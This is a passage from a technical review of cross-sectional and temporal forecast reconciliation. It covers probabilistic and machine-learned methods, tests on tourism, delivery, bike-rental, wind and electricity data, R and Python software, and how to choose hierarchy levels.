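The last method in the table has the worst CRPS but the best energy score. This is probably because 380 of the 525 series are regional, so they dominate the average CRPS ratio, whereas the energy score mostly reflects the country and the large states. A tourism ministry and a small region could reasonably choose different methods.

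Bootstrap scenarios were less reliable here. Five of the six reconciliation methods had a worse energy score than the unreconciled bootstrap forecasts, by 5% to 24%. The paper says structural weights consistently improve both scores, but this is true only of the Gaussian scenarios. With bootstrap scenarios, their energy score was 1.085.

For the Gaussian draws, the four structures performed almost identically when the sample matrix was not shrunk. With block-diagonal weights, their relative CRPS was between 0.951 and 0.956. Shrinking the matrix before drawing raised it to 1.072 for the global structure, 1.032 for the detailed-series structure and 0.985 for the high-frequency structure, but it stayed at 0.950 for the bottom-level structure. Shrinking the global matrix makes the errors of the year and its months look almost independent, so reconciliation averages them as if they were separate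 pieces of evidence, which probably makes the ranges too narrow. These results, which appear only in the online appendix, are the paper's best evidence for the reduced structures.

Computing time was manageable. At the first forecast origin in the tourism data, drawing 1,000 Gaussian scenarios took about eleven minutes on a desktop computer, and the bootstrap took one minute. Reconciling all the scenarios took about 7 seconds with series variances, 50 to 60 seconds with block-diagonal weights, and seven to eight minutes with the two new shrinkage matrices. *Package ‘FoReco’* (2026), the package's manual on CRAN, the main archive of R software, lists probabilistic reconciliation for all three types of hierarchy.

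### Larger gains at lower frequencies

In both datasets, reconciliation improved the annual forecasts most. Compared with the Gaussian base forecasts, joint reconciliation with series variances cut the CRPS of quarterly GDP forecasts by 1.8%, half-yearly ones by 7.2% and annual ones by 15.4%. For tourism, the best joint method cut the CRPS by 1.9% for monthly forecasts and only 3.5% for annual ones. The energy score for tourism improved by 2% for monthly forecasts and 16% for annual ones. Earlier tests of point forecasts showed the same pattern, which arises because the annual models have the fewest observations.

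Girolimetto and colleagues also conclude that using both dimensions at once gives better results than partly bottom-up methods, especially at lower frequencies. This is more evident for tourism, which they attribute to monthly data having six frequencies and quarterly data only three. Each extra frequency brings out different features of a series, and joint reconciliation can use this information, unlike a method that sums the monthly forecasts.

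The CRPS results fit this account. For tourism, the best joint method beat the partly bottom-up method by 0.8% at the monthly frequency and 3.1% at the annual. For GDP, the corresponding margins over the better partly bottom-up method were 0.2% and 0.5%. But by the energy score, the partly bottom-up method beat four of the five joint methods on the tourism data and was slightly ahead of the best joint method on GDP.

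The GDP and tourism tests also differ in more than the number of frequencies. The GDP test used ARIMA models, while the tourism test used exponential smoothing. The tourism tables omit the partly bottom-up method, with variance weights across series, that nearly tied with joint reconciliation on GDP. The paper does not test the explanation directly, which would require keeping the tourism data and base models fixed, removing some of the six frequencies, and checking whether the advantage of joint reconciliation shrinks.

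## 2024 to 2026: Machine-learned reconciliation and tests on high-frequency data

All the methods so far adjust forecasts with a linear formula, and most take its weights from an error covariance matrix that forecasters can rarely estimate well. *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms, 2024) replaced the formula with models trained on past forecasts and outcomes. Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues had used this approach in 2021 to reconcile forecasts across series, and Girolimetto and Di Fonzo credit Rombouts and colleagues with the first version that works across both series and time.

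The main data come from Stuart, a European platform that connects businesses with independent couriers. Stuart uses half-hourly forecasts for small delivery areas to set couriers' pay, and daily forecasts to set each area's budget. Half-hourly data also provide far more past forecasts to learn from than monthly tourism data.

### Learning the adjustment from past forecasts

The method trains a separate model for each bottom-level series. The model predicts the series' next values from the base forecasts, and summing the predictions gives all the other nodes. If $\hat x_{bq}$ is the list of base forecasts relevant to series $b$ in period $q$, and $f_b$ is the trained model, then

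$$\tilde d_{bq} = f_b(\hat x_{bq}), \qquad \tilde Y = S\tilde D R' ,$$

where $\tilde D$ is the table of predictions, and $S$ and $R$ are the two summing matrices. The result is coherent whatever the models predict, because every aggregate is a sum of the same bottom-level values.

For London, the hierarchy has 117 delivery areas, 18 zones and the whole market, which makes 136 series at half-hourly, hourly and daily frequencies. A training row for the City of London area might cover 12:30 on a Tuesday. It contains the half-hourly forecasts of all 136 series for 12:30, and the area's own forecasts for the hour from 12:00 and for the whole day. The target is the number of deliveries customers ordered in that half-hour.

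This row has 136 + 3 − 1 = 138 inputs. Including every series at every frequency would give 3 × 136 = 408. Rombouts and colleagues chose the shorter list to save computing time. This choice relies on the assumption that most of the useful information about longer periods comes from an area's own hourly and daily forecasts, not those of other areas.

The training forecasts must come from periods that the base models have not seen, since in-sample forecasts look too accurate. Rombouts and colleagues therefore used a rolling procedure:

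1. Fit the base models to 20 weeks of data and forecast the next week.
2. Move the window forward by a week and repeat, until there are forecasts for four weeks.
3. Train each area's model on those four weeks of forecasts and actual values.
4. Refit the base models on all 24 weeks, forecast the coming week, and pass these forecasts through the trained models.
5. Round the predictions to whole, non-negative numbers and sum them.

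The platform operates for 34 half-hours a day, so four weeks of forecasts give each area's model 4 × 7 × 34 = 952 training rows. A week later, three of those four weeks of forecasts can be reused.

Rombouts and colleagues tried three models built from regression trees: a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. A regression tree splits the training rows into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the market forecast is above a certain level, and predicts the average outcome in each group. The random forest averages 500 trees, which differ because each split considers only a random selection of the inputs. XGBoost and LightGBM use boosting, which builds trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

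### Deliveries in London

The London data run from September 2022 to September 2023, and the test covers the last 31 weeks, with forecasts up to a week ahead. The base forecasts came from seasonal ARIMA, exponential smoothing, the value in the same slot a week earlier, and an equal-weight average of the three. The linear methods used for comparison were bottom-up forecasting, the averaging method in both orders, the iterative method, and joint reconciliation with series variances.

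The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of total demand, averaged over the series at each level. All rows except the first use seasonal ARIMA base forecasts.

| Method | Areas, half-hourly | Areas, daily | Market, half-hourly | Market, daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's value | 35.8 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Base forecasts | 31.2 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| Bottom-up | 31.2 | 16.4 | 15.1 | 12.9 |
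| Averaging, across series first | 30.1 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Joint, series variance | 30.4 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| Random forest | 28.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| XGBoost | 32.0 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| LightGBM | 29.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The random forest cut the error of half-hourly forecasts for single areas, the forecasts that matter most to the platform, by 10% compared with the base forecasts and by 7% compared with the best linear method. XGBoost with its default settings did worse than every linear method and worse than not reconciling.

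The gains were larger for the whole market, but the simplest forecast, which repeated last week's value, had a half-hourly error of 7.9% there. This was lower than the error of any reconciled forecast, whichever base forecasts and method Rombouts and colleagues used.

Reconciliation also made the daily forecasts worse, and the best ones at all three geographical levels were unreconciled. Exponential smoothing was best for areas (8.4%) and for the market (4.7%), and the average of the three base forecasts was slightly better than it for zones. The linear methods increased the errors most, roughly doubling the daily market error of the ARIMA forecasts. They took their weights from one-step errors, which understate the errors of half-hourly forecasts up to 238 steps ahead, and this probably moved the daily forecasts too far towards the sums of the half-hourly ones. The learned models have a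 different weakness, because they are trained for accuracy only on single areas in single half-hours, and small errors in the same direction add up over a day.

The learned method depended much less on the quality of the base forecasts. The random forest's half-hourly area error was 27.6% with last week's values as inputs, 28.1% with exponential smoothing and 28.0% with ARIMA. Rombouts and colleagues conclude that searching through many base models is unnecessary.

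Last week's values, used as forecasts, already add up, so linear reconciliation leaves them unchanged. But the random forest cut their half-hourly area error from 35.8% to 27.6%. Used this way, it is in effect a forecasting model that predicts an area's demand from last week's demand across the city.

### Inputs, tuning and computing time

Rombouts and colleagues used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among a model's inputs, to measure how much each input mattered for the City of London area. The half-hourly forecasts for other areas together accounted for almost 40% of the total importance. The area's own half-hourly and hourly forecasts also had a large share, while its daily forecast and the zone and market forecasts contributed little. The daily forecast is the same for every half-hour of a day, so it takes only 28 different values in the 952 training rows, which may limit how much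 a model can learn from it.

In small-scale experiments on the delivery data, the full list of 408 inputs gave no substantial gain over the short one.

On an office computer, training one model with default settings took about seven seconds for a random forest and one second for XGBoost or LightGBM. Training all 117 random forests one after another would take about 14 minutes. Tuning (searching for better model settings) took 400 to 900 seconds per model, or 13 to 29 hours for all the areas.

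Tuning helped XGBoost most, cutting its half-hourly area error from 32.0% to 27.9%. The random forest's error barely changed (28.0% to 27.8%). Tuning made some market forecasts worse; LightGBM's half-hourly error, for example, rose from 8.3% to 9.2%. Rombouts and colleagues therefore recommend the random forest with default settings.

### When demand suddenly changes

On 14 June 2023, demand collapsed in Bolton Central, one of Manchester's 24 delivery areas. The whole market went from about 15 times as large as this area to about 250 times as large. Such breaks are common on delivery platforms because clients move some of their locations to competitors.

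The table gives the half-hourly error for areas, with ARIMA base forecasts. The middle row covers the month after the break.

| Period | Base | Joint, series variance | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 June | 35.5 | 34.7 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 34.2 |
| 14 June to 14 July | 81.2 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 75.2 |
| After 14 July | 71.7 | 69.3 | 42.1 | 48.6 | 43.9 |

In the month after the break, the random forest was slightly worse than joint linear reconciliation. It then recovered, while the linear methods stayed close to the base forecasts. The learned models train on the latest four weeks, so by mid-July all their training rows came from after the break, and they could learn that the base forecasts for Bolton Central were far too high. The base models still used 24 weeks of data, mostly from before the break. Linear reconciliation only divides up the gaps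 between forecasts and cannot directly correct such a bias.

The error measure exaggerates this advantage. When an area's demand collapses, even a modest error becomes a huge percentage of that demand, which raises the average over all 24 areas. Rombouts and colleagues also scaled each area's error by the past error of using last week's value as the forecast. On that measure, the random forest improved on the base forecasts by 17% after 14 July, compared with 41% in the table.

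### Bicycle rentals in New York

The other test uses public data on Citi Bike rentals in 2023, counted every half-hour in six hexagonal cells of New York City. The hierarchy has seven series (the cells and their sum) and ten frequencies from half-hourly to daily. The models are trained on 28 days of past forecasts and forecast one day ahead. The test covers 197 days from June to December.

With ARIMA base forecasts, the random forest cut the half-hourly error for cells from 34.7% to 26.1%, while the joint linear method cut it to 31.7%. For the sum of the cells, the random forest cut the error from 29.2% to 21.4%, and the joint linear method cut it to 27.5%. The random forest was also the only reconciliation method that was consistently more accurate than using last week's values as the forecast.

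Daily forecasts again gained little or nothing from reconciliation. For cells, the daily error was 15.5% for the ARIMA base forecasts, 15.9% for the random forest and 17.6% for the joint linear method. For the sum of the cells, the random forest had a lower error than the ARIMA base forecasts (14.9% against 15.7%), but exponential smoothing without reconciliation was slightly better still (14.7%).

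The choice of inputs mattered more than it did for deliveries. Using every series at every frequency changed the errors for cells by −5% to +1%, depending on the model, base forecasts and frequency. It changed the errors for the sum of the cells by −2% to +6%, so the extra inputs mostly reduced errors for the cells but often increased them for the total.

### Gains and losses compared with the linear formula

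The learned method does not estimate or invert a covariance matrix. London has 136 × 52 = 7,072 nodes a day, so the full matrix for joint linear reconciliation would contain about 25 million variances and covariances. The learned method trains 117 separate models, and adding another area requires one more model and one more input to each existing model. The models can also make adjustments that a fixed set of weights cannot, such as correcting a forecast only when it is unusually high.

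However, the learned method has no guarantee comparable to the linear formula's minimum-trace guarantee, whose conditions rarely hold in practice. It can make good forecasts worse, as it did with London's daily forecasts.

The adjustments are also harder to explain. With the linear formula, a forecaster can see how much each base forecast contributes to each reconciled one. A random forest has 500 trees for every area, and importance measures such as SHAP only summarise what the trees do.

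The learned method also needs many past forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes, while structural weights need no past errors. Four weeks of half-hourly data provide 952 training rows, but the tourism board's monthly series would need 79 years to provide as many. A random forest's predictions are averages of past outcomes, so they can never exceed the highest value in the training data, which would be a serious drawback for a series that keeps growing.

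Neural networks can avoid a separate reconciliation step, but two recent examples each cover only one dimension. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (2025) presents a network with a module for each frequency, whose forecasts add up over time without further adjustment. *Learning to Forecast on Multiple Spatiotemporal Hierarchies* (2026) trains networks on several groupings of the same series at once, which gave more accurate forecasts than training on a single grouping.

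### Out-of-sample errors also help linear methods

The delivery and bicycle tests cannot show how much of the gain comes from non-linear adjustments, because the learned models were trained on out-of-sample forecasts while the linear methods used weights estimated from in-sample residuals. A linear regression trained on the same data as the learned models would have separated the two effects, but Rombouts and colleagues did not include one.

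*Balancing Accuracy and Costs in Cross-Temporal Hierarchies* (Abolghasemi, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024; published in *Applied Energy* in 2025) indicates that out-of-sample errors alone can make a large difference. It tested linear methods on ten-minute wind power data from 22 turbines at two British wind farms, covering January 2020 to March 2021. Two of its three authors had developed the joint linear method, so the test is not fully independent.

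They forecast eight hours ahead at ten frequencies, from ten minutes to eight hours, with linear regression and LightGBM as base models. Each method used either in-sample residuals or errors from a separate 92-day validation period. The table gives the mean squared error relative to a naive forecast, averaged over the ten frequencies, for LightGBM base forecasts.

| Method | In-sample residuals | Validation errors |
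|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| Partly bottom-up | 0.936 | 0.892 |
| Joint, structural | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Joint, series variance | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| Joint, block-diagonal | 0.892 | 0.855 |
| Joint, autocovariance | 0.883 | 0.832 |
| Iterative | 0.893 | 0.825 |

Using validation errors instead of in-sample residuals improved every method that estimates weights, and cut the iterative method's error by 7.6%. Structural weights, which ignore past errors, performed best when the other methods used in-sample residuals. When those methods used validation errors, only the autocovariance and iterative methods were more accurate than structural weights, by 0.6% and 1.4%.

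Reconciliation again helped most at the lower frequencies. The iterative method using validation errors cut the base forecasts' error by 35% for eight-hour totals and by 9% for ten-minute forecasts. Using in-sample residuals, it was slightly worse than the base forecasts for every block length from 20 to 80 minutes. The partly bottom-up method, which here summed forecasts over time, was worse than the base forecasts for every block length up to 160 minutes.

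Abolghasemi and colleagues also looked at how forecast errors affect a wind farm. Producing less than forecast leads to fines, and producing more can leave the farm with energy it cannot sell. For ten-minute forecasts of total output, the base forecasts had the smallest shortfalls but the largest surpluses, while the iterative and autocovariance methods had smaller surpluses. For eight-hour totals, the base forecasts tended to be too high, which led to larger shortfalls. The study measures shortfalls and surpluses only as percentages of output, so it does not establish whether the more accurate forecasts would have saved money.

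### FoRecoML and a test on Italian electricity

The R package FoRecoML implements the learned method, complementing the linear ones in FoReco. Girolimetto and colleagues, including Rombouts and Wilms, describe its function for cross-temporal hierarchies in their 2026 software paper. The function takes the new base forecasts, past base forecasts for a validation period, the actual bottom-level values for that period, and the adding-up rules. It trains a model for each bottom-level series and returns a coherent table of forecasts. Users can choose random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM or any regression model from the machine-learning package mlr3, with either the short or the full list of inputs. They can also save the trained models and apply them to later forecasts without retraining.

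The paper illustrates the packages with hourly electricity use in Italy's seven bidding zones, the regions that make up the country's power market. Including the national total and eight frequencies, from hourly to daily, gives 480 nodes a day. Seasonal ARIMA models produced the base forecasts. Both the learned and the linear methods used out-of-sample forecasts for 179 days, so neither had the advantage of better training errors.

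The table gives the root mean squared error for the national total, relative to the base forecasts. The paper's example of a learned model is XGBoost, and both linear methods use shrinkage.

| Method | Hourly, one day ahead | Daily, one day ahead | Hourly, two days ahead | Daily, two days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, over time only | 0.202 | 0.109 | 0.412 | 1.014 |
| Linear, joint | 0.161 | 0.270 | 0.192 | 0.447 |
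| Machine learning, both dimensions | 0.343 | 0.611 | 0.853 | 1.433 |

Joint linear reconciliation beat the learned method at all eight frequencies on both horizons. Two days ahead, the learned forecasts were worse than the base forecasts at six of the eight frequencies. But the test is a software demonstration that covers only 29 and 30 June 2025, and each daily figure depends on a single forecast. A different pair of days could easily reverse the ranking.

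## 2017 to 2026: Choosing which levels to build

FoReco and FoRecoML both start from a hierarchy that the user has already chosen. Once the levels are set, the joint summing matrix is easy to write down as the Kronecker product of the cross-sectional and temporal summing matrices, but there is no formula for choosing the levels. A tourism board can forecast zones as well as states and regions, or skip the zones. It can also add two-month and four-month totals, even if nobody needs them. Each addition changes the reconciled forecasts, including the monthly regional ones that appear in every version of the hierarchy.

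Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos asked in 2019 "how many different hierarchical levels are enough". In their view, a hierarchy needs at least the levels at which somebody makes decisions, and further levels can help because each one adds information. They thought the main limit was the cost of collecting and processing data, which they expected to fall. An analyst can start with the data at hand, since adding a level later is easy.

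Extra levels can also make forecasts less accurate. If the forecaster knew the error covariance matrix, an extra forecast would never increase the expected error, because the formula could give it a weight of zero. In practice, the forecaster estimates the weights from past errors, and each new node adds a variance and a covariance with every existing node to estimate. Suppose a forecast has an error variance of 4, and a new level adds a second forecast of the same quantity with an independent error of variance 40. The best combination gives the new forecast a weight of 1/11 and lowers the variance to about 3.6. If the forecaster has too little data to tell which forecast is more accurate and weights them equally, the variance rises to 11.

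### Frequencies that fit into the year

Forecasters usually keep only the block lengths that divide the longest period evenly, because most seasonal models need a whole number of blocks per cycle. Five-month blocks would also line up with calendar years only every five years. A hierarchy with both five-month blocks and years would need a longest period of five years, so twenty years of data would give four observations at the top level instead of twenty.

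The table lists the blocks that remain for common kinds of data.

| Data and longest period | Periods in the cycle | Block lengths | Nodes per cycle | Possible trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in a year | 4 | 4, 2, 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Days in a week | 7 | 7, 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Three-hour periods in a day | 8 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Months in a year | 12 | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 28 | 3 |
| Hours in a day | 24 | 24, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 4 |
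| Weeks in a 52-week year | 52 | 52, 26, 13, 4, 2, 1 | 98 | 3 |

Weeks fit badly because a year contains 52.18 of them on average, not a whole number. According to *Forecasting weekly data* (2014), a post on statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, ARIMA and exponential smoothing tend to forecast weekly data poorly even when the year is approximated as 52 weeks. The post suggests a regression on sine and cosine waves, whose cycle can be 52.18 weeks long, with an ARIMA model for the errors.

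That solves the forecasting problem, but weeks still don't add up exactly to calendar months or years. A week that begins on 29 January has three days in January and four in February, so neither month is a sum of whole weeks. A 52-week year has 364 days and drifts against the calendar by about a week every six years. Adding a 53rd week now and then corrects the drift, but 53 is prime, so those years can't be divided into equal halves or quarters of whole weeks. With daily data, weeks and months are both sums of days, but the summing matrix changes from year to year because months differ in length and weeks cross their boundaries at different points.

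The last column of the table counts the ways to arrange the blocks in a tree, with each block inside exactly one longer block and as many levels as possible. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto cite a result by Yang and colleagues (2017) that a single tree can hold every level only if the number of periods is a power of a prime, such as 4, 7 or 8. A day of eight three-hour periods has block lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each length divides the next, so the blocks nest. Twelve has two different prime factors, 2 and 3, so monthly data have both two-month and three-month blocks. These don't nest, because the quarter from January to March includes only half of the March and April block.

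Least squares doesn't require a tree, but a forecaster who wants one for monthly data can put any of three pairs of levels between the year and the month: half-years and quarters, half-years and two-month blocks, or four-month and two-month blocks. The first pair gives 19 nodes a year, compared with 28 when all six block lengths are used. For the 111 tourism series, this lowers the number of variances and covariances in the joint matrix from 4.8 million to 2.2 million. FoReco has accepted a subset of the block lengths since May 2021, according to its release notes.

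### Whether extra frequencies improve the forecasts

The extra frequencies may add little when the model for the highest frequency is good. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024) showed in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* that the optimal reconciliation method for temporal hierarchies of ARIMA models aligns with bottom-up forecasting. This makes sense because past annual totals are sums of past monthly values, so an annual model adds no information to a correct monthly model. In their simulations, the result extended to more complex models and to some misspecified ones, and tests on real data gave similar results.

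In simulations from the 2015 paper on temporal hierarchies, by contrast, bottom-up forecasting did badly when the monthly models missed the trend. The value of extra frequencies therefore depends on which errors the monthly model makes and how large they are, which a forecaster rarely knows in advance.

Others have tried to improve temporal hierarchies without changing the levels. Spiliotis, Petropoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019), in *Improving the forecasting performance of temporal hierarchies*, tested three strategies: averaging the forecasts of several methods, correcting their bias, and using temporal hierarchies for only some series. The third strategy addresses a problem with the annual level. Annual data have no seasonal pattern, so combining forecasts across frequencies can weaken the pattern in the monthly forecasts. On monthly series from the M and M3 forecasting competitions, the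 strategies made forecasts more accurate and less biased.

Nystrup, Lindström and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensionality reduction in forecasting with temporal hierarchies*, kept all the levels but reduced how much the forecaster has to estimate. They used an eigendecomposition to break the error structure into patterns ordered by importance, and kept the main ones. On electricity load and financial volatility, this could improve accuracy at every frequency. All of these studies tested only temporal hierarchies, with each series treated separately.

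### Crossed groupings, uneven branches and duplicate series

The larger Australian tourism dataset groups visitor nights by place and by purpose of travel (holidays, visits to friends and relatives, business, and other). Crossing 111 places with five purpose categories, including the total, gives 111 × 5 = 555 nominal series. Adding three age groups and their total would multiply this by four, to 2,220.

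Only 525 of these are distinct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* that six of the zones contain a single region. Each of these zones therefore has the same data as its region in all five purpose categories.

| | Country | States | Zones | Regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, all purposes together | 1 | 7 | 27 | 76 | 111 |
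| Nominal, by purpose | 4 | 28 | 108 | 304 | 444 |
| Nominal, both | 5 | 35 | 135 | 380 | 555 |
| Distinct, both | 5 | 35 | 105 | 380 | 525 |

Duplicates usually come from branches of unequal depth. In an example by Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, a total splits into A and B, and A splits again into A1 and A2, but B does not split. B is a bottom-level series but could also be placed at the same level as A. Software that requires every branch to have the same depth needs B at both levels.

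The second copy changes the reconciled forecasts even though it adds no information. If the country's forecasts are 100 for the total and 60 and 30 for its two regions, reconciliation with equal weights gives 96.7, 63.3 and 33.3. If region 1 is also a zone, its forecast appears twice, so any change to it counts twice in the least-squares problem. The result is then 96, 62 and 34.

Estimating correlations doesn't automatically solve this. Duplicates make the sample covariance matrix non-invertible. Shrinkage makes it invertible only by pulling the correlation between the copies below one, so the copies count as partly separate evidence.

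The duplicates seem to have little effect on the tourism data. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on the geographic hierarchy with and without them, and the results generally agreed, except with the unshrunken sample covariance matrix.

### Building groups from the data

In *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering*, Zhang, Panagiotelis and Li (2024) replaced geographic middle levels with groups of similar series. The rationale, also found in earlier clustering studies, was that adding up similar noisy series might reveal a pattern that a model can forecast.

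They used the tourism data, with 304 bottom-level series, and monthly deaths in the United States from 1999 to 2019, with 98 causes at the bottom level. They compared series by their raw values, their past forecast errors, or summary features of either, such as trend strength. Combining these with two distance measures and two clustering algorithms gave twelve methods. K-medoids makes a single layer of groups, while agglomerative clustering starts with every series on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups, which produces many nested layers.

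All versions used exponential smoothing for the forecasts and minimum trace with shrinkage for reconciliation. The first forecast used 96 months of data, and the forecasts ran twelve months ahead from 121 origins for tourism and 145 for mortality. The error measure divides each series' root mean squared error by that of a forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier. It covers only the top and bottom series, which all versions share.

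| Hierarchy | Middle series, tourism | Error, tourism | Middle series, mortality | Error, mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | – | 0.6945 | – | 0.7530 |
| Top and bottom levels only | 0 | 0.6944 | 0 | 0.7528 |
| Natural groups | 250 | 0.6913 | 21 | 0.7501 |
| Best k-medoids version | 21 | 0.6938 | 7 | 0.7528 |
| Best agglomerative version | 302 | 0.6909 | 96 | 0.7496 |
| All clusterings in one hierarchy | – | 0.7068 | – | 0.8091 |

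The cluster counts are averages for each algorithm. The natural tourism hierarchy has 250 middle series, or 220 without the 30 duplicates.

Middle levels helped only a little. The best clustering lowered the error by 0.5% for tourism and 0.4% for mortality compared with having no middle level, and the natural groups did almost as well. Ten of the twelve clustering methods were significantly better than the two-level hierarchy on the tourism data, but none were on the mortality data. The tourism average covers 305 series, only one of them national, so it is a poor measure of accuracy for national forecasts.

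Putting all the clusterings into one hierarchy made the forecasts worse than the unreconciled ones, by 1.8% for tourism and 7.5% for mortality. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the covariance matrix had become too large to estimate. For tourism, the combined hierarchy could have as many as about 1,900 middle series, and therefore about 2.5 million variances and covariances to estimate from at most 216 months of training data.

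### Similar groups or simply more groups

A clustered hierarchy could do better because its groups contain similar series, or just because more groups give more forecasts to combine. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues kept the shape of each hierarchy but shuffled its bottom-level series at random. A group containing Sydney and the Hunter region, for example, might become one containing Sydney and a desert region. They made 100 shuffled versions of each hierarchy and compared average ranks.

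On the mortality data, the best clustering ranked near the middle of its randomly grouped twins in forecast accuracy. The natural hierarchy, which groups series by cause of death, was no better than most of its own twins, and three were significantly better. Random grouping could therefore match the accuracy of grouping by cause of death.

For tourism, the natural hierarchy ranked fifth and was significantly better than 68 of its twins. The best clustering ranked first, although 30 of its twins were statistically indistinguishable from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shape of the hierarchy is the main source of the gains in both datasets, which seems too strong for tourism. If the grouping made no difference, a hierarchy would rank in the top five of 101 only about 5% of the time. They acknowledge that grouping may matter more for tourism because the regional series are so noisy.

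They also took an equal-weight average of the reconciled forecasts from different clustered hierarchies, and it was more accurate than any individual clustering method. Each hierarchy needs only a smaller covariance matrix, so averaging avoids the estimation problem that made the combined hierarchy inaccurate. However, the average covers only the top and bottom series, because the middle series differ between hierarchies.

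The neural network in *Graph-based Time Series Clustering for End-to-End Hierarchical Forecasting* (2023) learns how to group the series while it learns to forecast. Trainable matrices assign the series to groups at each level, and a least-squares step with equal weights makes the network's forecasts add up. These experiments, like those of Zhang and colleagues, built levels across series but not across time.

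### Keeping a series but ignoring its forecast

A forecaster may need a level in the output but distrust its base forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya (2025) developed methods that select which base forecasts to use, give the others a weight of zero, and still produce a reconciled forecast for every series.

With a national forecast of 100 and regional forecasts of 60 and 30, ignoring the national forecast gives 90, 60 and 30, the bottom-up result. Ignoring region 1 gives 100, 70 and 30, because its value is the national forecast minus region 2's. The selection can only drop forecasts whose values can be computed from the remaining ones, so it cannot ignore both regions, since the national forecast alone does not determine how to split the total.

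Wang and colleagues, a different group, reduce the influence of bad forecasts without selecting series. Least squares spreads a mismatch in the totals over many forecasts, so one bad forecast alters others. The group instead minimises the sum of absolute adjustments, which tends to change a few forecasts a lot and leave the rest alone.

They tested this on the geographic tourism hierarchy with exponential smoothing, for horizons of one to twelve months. With equal weights, absolute adjustments cut the root mean squared error of the regional forecasts by 5.1% compared with the base forecasts, while least squares cut it by 1.1%. For the national forecast, the reductions were 1.7% and 0.4%. But when they used absolute adjustments with a shrunken covariance matrix, the national error rose by 180%. Selection and absolute adjustments deal with series in one period, and neither test included a temporal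 hierarchy.

### What the software builds

The user must supply FoReco with the cross-sectional matrix and the base forecasts, but it can work out the block lengths from the longest one by finding all the lengths that divide it. It also removes empty rows from the cross-sectional matrix, warns about duplicated series, and can convert between hierarchies with equal and unequal branches. For the learned method, FoRecoML lets the user limit the inputs, for example to the series on the path from a region up to the country.

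Girolimetto and colleagues describe their packages as the first to cover cross-sectional, temporal and cross-temporal reconciliation. Their comparison of R and Python packages leaves out Nixtla's HierarchicalForecast, a Python package that reconciles across series and across time in separate steps.

Nixtla's tutorial *Geographical and Temporal Hierarchical Forecasting on Australian Tourism Data* uses quarterly data and holds back the last eight quarters for testing. The user lists the geographic groupings and specifies how many quarters each longer period contains. Nixtla's package then adds up the data, builds the summing matrices and reconciles the forecasts. Top-down and middle-out methods are not available for the crossed groupings in this example, and the temporal step does not support weights based on in-sample errors, such as shrinkage.

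The tutorial reconciles across series, then makes new base forecasts for the temporal step. As described, its final forecasts add up over time but may not add up across regions. To get both, a user has to pass the output of one step to the other. A single pass is enough if both steps use equal weights, the weighting that scored best in the tutorial.

Both packages save the user much of the work of building matrices, but neither checks whether a level improves accuracy or suggests which levels to leave out.

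### What a systematic method would have to decide

A systematic method would need to start with the most detailed series, the highest frequency and the longest period, because these determine the size of the problem and how much data there is to estimate the weights. It would also need a calendar in which every block fits into the longest period, a rule for duplicates, and a list of the levels that people use.

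For every other level, the forecaster would have to measure whether the extra forecasts justify the extra weights. Candidate hierarchies need to be compared on the same series, such as the top and bottom series that Zhang and colleagues used. The choice also depends on the covariance matrix, because a level that helps with simple variance weights may do harm when the forecaster has to estimate its correlations with everything else.

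If the forecaster always keeps the national total, the detailed series, the months and the years in the tourism data, six levels across series and four frequencies remain optional, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hierarchies. Testing them all is feasible because the base forecast for a series is the same in every hierarchy and needs computing only once. Choosing between them is harder. When the differences are around half a per cent, the best of 1,024 candidates in one test period may have won by luck and may not be the best in the next, so the forecaster needs separate data for choosing and for testing.

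The method would also have to decide whether every series gets the same frequencies. Few people need annual forecasts for small regions, but dropping them would leave gaps in the table of series and periods, and the Kronecker formula would no longer apply. The method would also have to choose the levels across series and across time together. The national total and the annual total both smooth out noise, so a zone level that helps monthly forecasts may add little once the hierarchy includes quarterly and annual forecasts. The tests of clustering and series selection used only one frequency, so they can't show whether this happens.
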